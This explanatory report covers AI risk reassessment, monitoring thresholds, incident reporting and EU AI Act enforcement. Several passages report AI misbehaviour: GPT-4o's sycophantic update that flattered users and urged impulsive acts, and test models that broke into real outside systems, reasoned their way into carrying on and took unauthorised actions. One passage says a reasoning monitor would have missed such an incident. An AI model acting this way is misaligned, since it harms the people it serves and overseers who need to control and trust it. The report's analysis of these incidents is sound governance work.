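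The people who see the harm may have no duty to report it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act requires both providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, only providers must report them. The reports go to different authorities, and no authority has to combine or publish the reports it receives.

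Incident reporting for pesticides may be a better model than reporting for medicines when harm is spread across many people and places. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine US industries. The pesticide reporting network includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and several government agencies, because no single group sees all the harm. Schools, banks and employers could have similar roles for AI. Wei and Heim also warn against using one system both to learn from incidents and to punish companies, since people are less likely to volunteer information to an agency that might fine them.

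### What public incident databases leave out

Without pooled official reports, researchers depend heavily on public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents can rise because journalists are paying more attention, because more people are using AI, or because AI is doing more harm per use. These databases also include sudden, dramatic events reported in English more often than slow, widespread ones.

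The researchers illustrate the problem with conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Two incident databases gave little information about the trend in such cases. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but two of the later entries described widespread problems instead of individual cases, so the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. In a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, matches rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

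Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated harm and exposure separately, using surveys, user numbers and OpenAI's published figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

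By these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm grew. The researchers give a 59% probability that this trend is "mitigating" and assign most of the remaining probability to "unclassifiable".

The separation is an improvement on counting news stories, but the inputs are weak. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the researchers applied the results to every company's chatbot. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so both percentages probably overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. The method also depends on people leaving a record of their exposure. The researchers could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams because criminals don't report failed attempts.

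### A monitoring plan for the assistant

For each assumption behind the assistant's approval, the monitoring plan should name something the company can measure, a threshold for action and a person who has to act. The thresholds here are invented.

| Indicator | Source | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get past every safeguard | Weekly attack tests | More than 0.1% | Head of safeguards |
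| Conversations with invented references | Random sample each week | 10% above the rate at approval | Head of model quality |
| Users who spend hours a day with the assistant | Account data | More than 6% of users | Chief risk officer |
| Emails that users approve within two seconds | App logs | More than 20% of approvals | Head of email and calendar |
| Scams that share a method | Banks, police, other AI companies | 20 linked reports in 30 days | Head of fraud prevention |
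| Office workers' unaided writing | Yearly comparison by a university | Results can't rule out a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation | Chief risk officer |
| Serious incidents | Report forms, police and media reports | Any reasonable suspicion | Incident manager on duty |

The company has to allow for random variation when it sets each threshold. Suppose 1% of conversations contained an invented reference when it approved the model, and it now checks 100,000 conversations a week. If the rate hasn't changed, it should expect about 1,000 cases a week. With a threshold only 5% above that, chance alone would set off the alarm about three times a year, and staff might start ignoring it. With a threshold 10% above, a false alarm would happen less than once in 20 years, but a real rise of 5% would usually go unnoticed. The company can detect such a rise by also checking the total every 13 weeks,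 because a 5% rise over that period would be far too large to be due to chance.

Each indicator's owner needs the authority to restrict a feature as soon as the indicator passes its threshold, before the company has worked out how much of the assessment to repeat. The head of the consumer app would know the most about heavy use but may earn a bonus for increasing it, so the plan makes the chief risk officer the owner of that indicator.

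The head of fraud prevention has a harder job, because banks, police forces and rival companies hold most of the evidence and may have no duty to share it. The plan should list which of them have agreed to send reports, so that nobody takes a lack of reports as evidence that no scams occurred.

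## Reassessing when the model, its uses or the world changes

When an indicator passes its threshold, the company has to decide how much of the assessment to repeat, based on what has changed. If the company has retrained the model, its old test results may no longer apply. If people have started using the same model for something new, the test results may still apply, but the estimates of exposure and harm may be out of date.

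| What changes | Example for the assistant | What the company can see |
|---|---|---|
| The company alters the model | It retrains the model or rewrites its instructions | The change itself, but not all its effects |
| Someone adds tools, memory or computing power | A travel firm lets the assistant pay for bookings | Its own products, and only part of what other firms build |
| Users find new uses | People ask whether to end their marriages | Patterns in its own app, but not what users do next |
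| Other companies release new models | Anyone can download a model that writes equally good scams | The release, but not who uses the model |
| Society adapts or becomes dependent | Banks delay unusual transfers, or offices stop teaching junior staff to write | Very little without outside studies |

Computing power is on the list because a model can often solve harder problems without retraining when it has longer to reason. Other companies' models matter because they change the baseline against which the company measures the risk it adds.

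Dependence on a model can make a harm more severe even if the model and the number of users stay the same. If an AI assistant that writes a hospital's discharge letters fails for an hour, this is a nuisance while staff can still write the letters themselves, but a serious problem once they no longer can.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

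The model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself. But OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk, and its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call". Its early explanation is that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

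By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Even a few days meant a lot of exposure, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good.

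The company had expected "a fairly subtle update", so a rule requiring reassessment only for changes expected to be large might not have covered it. It would be safer to run the same short set of tests on the combined version after every change, and use the results to decide whether the change is large.

OpenAI also noticed that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Excessive agreement from the model is a bigger hazard for someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than for someone choosing a font. The risk had therefore grown because of an unplanned change in use as well as the planned change to the model.

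### The tests that were supposed to be offline

In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The instructions for each test stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic explained in a September assessment that a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that protect the versions on sale, which is standard for such tests, so Anthropic was relying heavily on their isolation.

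Nobody had decided to give the models internet access, so nobody had a reason to reassess the risk. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that had also been online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also had to reassess its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. Researchers later reran parts of the most serious incident, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified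 carrying on. A company that stopped at the July explanation might have repaired the network without trying to change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also found that one of the safeguards, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

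Anthropic has since tightened its test environments, set requirements for the outside firms that run tests, and added tests for recklessness. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first that they thought the situation was simulated, which it was, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

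Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it doesn't help when a model is meant to be online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. An assessor should therefore check that a model assumed to be offline is offline, which a technician can test by trying to connect, and that an online model stays within its permissions.

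### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Banks and email services had not changed anything, but any risk assessment that assumed their encryption was sound now needed to be reviewed.

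The two companies had to reconsider what their models could help people do. They restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Organisations that rely on encryption face a different problem. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so a bank can't use the statement to calculate how exposed it is. It can still switch to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The bank could reasonably bring its move forward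 too, without waiting for a new estimate.

The change was also fast. In late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The joint statement came 130 days later. If the assistant's maker had reviewed this risk in late July and again six months later, the second review would have been in late January, after the joint statement.

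### How product regulators control changes

Product regulators mostly deal with changes the maker chooses to make. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must check before sale that the system meets the legal requirements, and must repeat the check after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first check, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

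A firm that corrects a spelling mistake in its recruitment tool hasn't substantially modified the tool, but it probably has if it starts selling it for choosing whom to dismiss. Retraining is harder to classify, because the firm may not know whether the tool still meets the requirements until after testing. The EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on the question in mid-2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

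Rules about change can also discourage improvements. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes that the guidelines still gave that date as 2 August 2026, although the duties now start later. The maker of an exempt recruitment tool could lose its exemption by redesigning the tool, even if the new design was fairer.

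In the US, the FDA can approve some changes to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan.

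The assistant's maker could use a similar plan for narrow changes, such as updating a filter or adding a language. It would save time and force the company to write down its pass marks before it saw the results. But the plan would catch only the problems its tests measured. OpenAI's update could have passed a plan built on the tests the company had in April 2025, because none of them measured sycophancy. The FDA can also hold a medical device to its intended use, but a similar limit is hard to define for the assistant. And a list of approved changes to the assistant wouldn't help when users, rivals or society change.

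### When the Code requires reassessment

Providers that follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have to reassess after a broader range of changes. Under Measure 1.2, they run quick tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify. These could be dates, stages of training, or moments when the model gets more users, tools or computing power. Providers widen the assessment if the quick tests, monitoring or incident reports suggest a problem.

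Under Measure 7.6, the provider must repeat the full process and update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. It doesn't have to redo any part that is still appropriate. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- a condition that the provider had said would invalidate its case has come about
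- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, or will
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the assessment was wrong

The first example refers to a list that providers must include in their original report. The list can be very useful if its entries are specific. Someone can check an entry like "The model can't reach the internet during cybersecurity tests" every day, but not one like "The risk landscape remains broadly stable."

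A provider that deliberately changes its model enough to trigger an update must finish the assessment before releasing the change. When something else triggers the update, the provider must finish within "a reasonable amount of time". A company that learns teenagers have started using its model as a therapist therefore has no fixed deadline for reassessing it.

Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. Under Measure 1.3, they must review their safety framework, the rules they apply to all their models, at least every 12 months. The review covers whether the rules are adequate for the coming year and whether the provider has followed them. A serious incident or a material change in risk can bring the review forward.

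A provider can skip the six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed. The exception for unchanged models is a weakness because regular reviews are most valuable for catching changes that nobody has noticed, and the provider must still respond to a new use only if it notices it. An unchanged model could go two years without a regular review while its users gradually came to depend on it.

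### Is six months short enough?

METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, publishes a measure of how quickly AI is improving. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task that an AI model would complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

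$$2^{\,t/3.6}$$

The length of tasks that the best public models can complete has been growing by a factor of about 3.2 every six months, or 10 every year. In November 2026, they could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach about 86 hours by late May 2027 and 270 hours by November 2027.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new doubling time is also accurate to within 10%, the lengths would grow between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold over six months.

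Capability is only one factor in risk, so none of this means that risk triples every six months. Some risks may rise in jumps. If an attack requires one continuous piece of work that would take a specialist 60 hours, an increase in the model's task length from 9 to 27 hours might add little risk, while an increase from 27 to 86 could add a lot. Other risks have little to do with task length. For example, GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April 2025, and that change did not depend on better programming ability.

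Task length can mislead even as a measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, multiplying task length by the same factor adds a more consistent amount of difficulty.

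Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a good reason not to use METR's trend to forecast how much office work AI will do. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which may be more like METR's tasks because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

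The trend also measures improvement from one generation of models to the next. An unaltered model won't improve threefold in six months, although people may get more out of it with better tools. If the provider replaces it with a much stronger model, the Code requires a full assessment first. The six-month interval is therefore less lax than the growth rate makes it seem. The main dangers are a series of small updates that the provider considers immaterial, and a comparison with rival models that is months out of date.

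The yearly review is harder to defend. If a provider set its next capability tier at five times its best model's current task length, and its new models kept up with the trend, they would reach that tier in about 8.4 months, before the review was due.

### Setting a margin from the growth rate

A provider can use the growth rate to calculate part of the safety margin that the Code requires. Suppose the assistant's maker decides it will need stronger safeguards once its models can complete 200-hour cybersecurity tasks half the time. Running the tests takes two weeks, and putting the safeguards in place takes another month. The maker should therefore act early enough to allow for growth until the next check and during the six weeks after it.

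| Time between checks | Growth before new safeguards are ready | Start work on safeguards at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 times | 84 hours |
| 6 months | 4.2 times | 47 hours |
| 12 months | 13 times | 15 hours |

If the company's best model can now complete 27-hour cybersecurity tasks, the company can wait with checks every three or six months, but must start at once with yearly checks. Allowing for a 2.3-fold error in the measured task length would lower the threshold for starting to about 20 hours with six-monthly checks, so the company would have to start now on that schedule too. With checks every three months, the threshold would be about 37 hours and the company could still wait.

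The growth rate only helps the company avoid passing the 200-hour level between checks. The company has to justify the choice of 200 hours separately, with scenarios and expert estimates of what attackers could do with a model at that level. It should also recalculate the margin whenever METR or someone else publishes a new growth rate.

### Dates, events and the cost of testing

A company that reassesses only on fixed dates will often be late. If it reassesses every six months and changes happen at random, a change will go unreviewed for three months on average. By contrast, OpenAI had to reverse its GPT-4o update within days.

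A company that reassesses risk only in response to events will miss changes it doesn't notice. It also has to judge which events are material, often when a product launch depends on the answer. Slow changes, such as a gradual rise in dependence or a series of minor updates, cause the most trouble because no single event may seem to call for a reassessment. These changes need a scheduled review date.

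Scheduled reviews are useful only if reviewers look for something new. Reviewers making a six-monthly check of Anthropic's test results in early 2026 could have repeated the belief that the models were offline. To test that belief, someone had to search the transcripts for signs of an internet connection.

Reassessing everything all the time isn't realistic either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one evaluation of task length, with about 1,000 runs, usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because staff have to check whether the model cheated. It adds that the older set of tasks couldn't reliably measure models beyond 16 hours, so METR needed harder ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost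 more than a million dollars. The yearly comparison of office workers can't be repeated for every update, however much the company spends.

The company can save effort by recording which test results and assumptions support each conclusion. If it changes the email tool, it can then repeat the work on private information and unread approvals, and leave its estimate for biological weapons alone. This will sometimes fail because nobody recorded a relevant connection. OpenAI found that users' stored memories could sometimes make sycophancy worse, which a team responsible only for memory might not have thought to test. A short set of tests covering the whole system is therefore worth running even after changes that seem to affect only one part.

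### A trigger list for the assistant

The thresholds and deadlines in this list are invented.

| Trigger | What the company repeats | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the model, its instructions or its filters | Short tests of the combined version, including sycophancy and invented references | Before release |
| A new tool, longer memory or more computing power | The hazard search for that function, and attack tests | Before release |
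| A written assumption fails, such as no more than 0.1% of dangerous requests getting through | Every estimate that relied on it | Restrict the feature at once, new estimate in 30 days |
| A sensitive use doubles its share of conversations in a year | Scope, hazards and exposure for that use | 60 days |
| A rival or downloadable model overtakes the assistant on dangerous tasks | The baseline, and the total risk from all such models | 30 days |
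| A serious incident or major discovery at another company | A check for the same weakness in the assistant | Start within 2 days |
| Three months since the last check | Capability tests, margins and comparison with the reference model | Fixed date |
| Twelve months since the last full review | The whole assessment, including the acceptance criteria and slow harms | Fixed date |

The row about sensitive uses would probably have helped OpenAI before April 2025, when more people were turning to ChatGPT for personal advice. The company would need to choose the categories in advance and keep the "other" category small enough for staff to notice a new use growing within it.

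The company also needs an exception for emergencies. If every test had to be completed before any change, OpenAI couldn't have rewritten the model's instructions that Sunday night to limit the damage. Staff should be able to switch off a feature or restore an earlier version immediately, but they still have to run the tests afterwards, because the earlier version may never have worked with the tools and filters the company has added since.

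## Assigning responsibility and checking the assessment

A trigger is useful only if somebody notices it and has the authority to act. For the infusion pump, that person usually works for the maker. The assistant's model is used in thousands of products, so several organisations share the work: the provider that trains the model, the firms that adapt it or build products on it, the deployers that use those products, and the regulators. Each has some duties under EU law but only part of the evidence.

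| | Main duties under the AI Act | Evidence it has | Evidence it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of an advanced model | Assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, inform firms that build on the model | Test results, and conversations in its own products | What happens after people act on an answer |
| Firm that builds a product | Assess the product if its use is high-risk | Its own product and customers | How the provider trained the model, and what happens in other firms' products |
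| Deployer | For some high-risk uses, assess the effect on fundamental rights | The people its own decisions affect | Whether the same thing happens elsewhere |
| Regulators | Check models (the AI Office) and high-risk systems (mostly national authorities) | What companies report or hand over | Harm that nobody reports |

Under the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025), the provider gives documentation to firms that build on its model. The provider normally has 14 days to answer their requests for any other information they need to understand the model's limits. The firm that supplies the housing charity's software could therefore ask how often the model invents tenancy law, but the charity generally has no duty to tell the provider when the advice is wrong.

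A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, and then has to document only the modification. This is fair to a small firm that didn't train the original. But retraining can weaken a safeguard the original provider relied on, so the two firms should agree in writing who will retest that safeguard.

From 2 December 2027, some deployers of high-risk systems will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant facts change. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The template could restore some of the safety work that police forces dropped when they stopped building their own tools, though only for uses on the high-risk list.

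### Harm that falls between organisations

Suppose 5,000 firms build products on the assistant's model and each product has 20,000 users. With the earlier example's background rate of 0.2% and relative risk of 1.01, each firm's users would have an average of 40.4 hospital stays a year instead of 40. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about six, so no firm could detect the difference. Across all the products, the model would cause 2,000 extra stays a year.

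The provider supplies all 5,000 firms but has no hospital records. A health ministry may have the records but doesn't know which patients used the model. Someone has to combine their information, and EU law doesn't clearly give anyone that job.

Companies also don't seem to focus most on the risks for which they are most responsible. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used a survey in which experts rated how responsible different organisations were for addressing each AI risk. The ratings took account of an organisation's duty to lead, its ability to help and how far it causes the harm. The paper found no apparent relationship between these ratings and the risks that companies acknowledged. A company may reduce a risk without acknowledging it, but outsiders will find this hard to check.

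Lawsuits could fill some of the gap. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims easier. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies behind one product. Clearer rules would help the widow, who can show what she lost and when.

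They would help much less with diffuse harm. A court that asks whether the assistant probably caused a patient's illness needs a probability above one half. On the simplest assumptions, if the relative risk is *R*, the share of users' cases that the assistant caused is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

The probability that the assistant caused a particular patient's hospital admission is above one half only if the assistant more than doubles the risk. With a relative risk of 1.01, it is about 1%. If the 10,000 patients whom the assistant put in hospital sued separately, they would all lose, because none could show that the assistant probably caused their own admission. A regulator can act on the total harm without showing which patients the assistant harmed.

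### Four responsibilities inside the provider

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who manages systemic risk within the company. It divides the work into four responsibilities, which typically go to different people:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board supervises how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risk and respond to incidents.
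- **Support and monitoring:** someone such as a chief risk officer helps the owners and checks their work, without running research or products as well.
- **Assurance:** internal auditors or outside reviewers tell the board whether the arrangements work.

The head of product could own the risk of gradual skill loss, while the chief risk officer commissions the yearly comparison of office workers and follows the results. An auditor would check that the comparison took place and that the board saw the results, including unwelcome ones. The board committee would decide whether the company had done enough.

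The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these rules and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because providers most need clarification there, and it gives providers a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. Providers must describe the division of work in their safety frameworks. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, and promote a culture in which those people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. The rule on resources matters most for slow harms. For example, a chief risk officer can't do much about loss of skill with the authority to order a five-year study but no budget for it.

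Few companies had published arrangements like these by 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes one way to provide the assurance. Internal auditors have better access than most outsiders but still work for the company, which is one reason the Code also calls for independent evaluators.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator?

Providers who follow the Code must test their models for systemic risks and also let qualified independent evaluators test them. The requirement for independent evaluation does not apply to models similar to a safe reference model, or to providers who search early and find no suitable evaluator. Providers who find no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

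The AI Office is still deciding who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a scoring system that the Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators must know the field, be skilled in testing for systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts mostly welcomed the proposal but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may still need the provider's goodwill to test the next model.

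Providers and evaluators also disagree about access. An outsider with full access could leak a model or trade secrets, and some in the industry would rather rely more on bug bounties and outside research. But an evaluator who gets only the finished product can't tell what the model would do without its filters. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the company was free to decide either way.

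The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves the main questions open, such as whether evaluators should see training data and internal logs, who should grade them, and when a provider may delay or redact their findings. Embedded evaluators could be especially useful for diffuse harms such as loss of skill, which a two-week test before release can't measure. With long-term access to usage data, they could help to design a randomised feature test and check that the company reports the result.

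### How companies' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the documents in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It scores each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped under four equally weighted headings.

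| | Median | Best company | Best practice from all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

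No company scored above 10% for having a way to find kinds of risk it hadn't already thought of, or for setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attacks that get through. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference.

For diffuse harms, the most relevant criterion is whether a company looks for new kinds of risk after release. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this. Meta and Cohere scored highest, at 50%, and Meta's framework describes regular threat-modelling exercises but doesn't specify how often they happen. Ten companies scored 10% or less on updating their risk models with newly discovered risks. Meta scored 75% on this, but its process starts only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario,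 so loss of skill would never trigger it.

These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one with a detailed document. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Meta came one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers work for SaferAI and disclose that it helped G42 write the framework that came third.

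The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI's first round of grading, in 2024, covered other public documents as well as frameworks, so comparing the two rounds wouldn't reliably show whether companies had improved.

A low score partly reflects how demanding the standard is, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods. The EU now expects more than most of these companies had promised. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

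### Results that outsiders can't compare

Even when companies test for the same risk, outsiders may not be able to compare the results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

The choice of baseline alone can greatly change a model's reported effect. Suppose people score 20 points on a planning task without help, 30 with an internet search, 40 with last year's model and 48 with the new one. Three companies with equally capable models and honest testers could report that their models multiply scores by 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2, depending on which baseline each used. A regulator who saw only those final figures would probably worry most about the company that reported 2.4, even though its model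 is no more capable than the others.

GovAI also found that evaluations focus on a model's standard release and cover other arrangements, such as special access for trusted users, less consistently. Outsiders have little information about how providers respond to worrying findings before and after release. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, evaluations of trusted access, and a named response for each capability threshold. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

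A standard format would help with diffuse harms too. If every provider tested its assistant on the same legal questions and reported the number of invented references per thousand questions, a regulator could at least see which assistants were getting worse.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

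On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wanted to know four things:

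- how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor use after release

Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. These could bring it evidence from beyond the providers' own logs, although people can only report harms they notice.

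KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September, after the incidents involving AI agents, that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments since those incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission also wanted information about signs that new models are harder to monitor. The request doesn't mean that the Commission has found either company in breach of the law, and a company could answer it without having a sound assessment.

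An open letter that Uuk summarises makes the related criticism that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) had argued in April that the Commission needs strong access rights to detect systemic risks. The draft enforcement rules also had a provision to stop providers tracking the Commission's evaluations. This is sensible, because a provider that could recognise the official tests might prepare for those tests and little else.

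Signing the Code doesn't prove that a provider complies with the Act. Martino Lena describes it as creating a presumption of compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Act reserves that presumption for official harmonised standards. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Which laws reach diffuse harm?

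The two best-known US state laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because vague promises are harder to break, the fines could encourage companies to promise less.

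SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm could fall below both limits, according to Gomez and colleagues. The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

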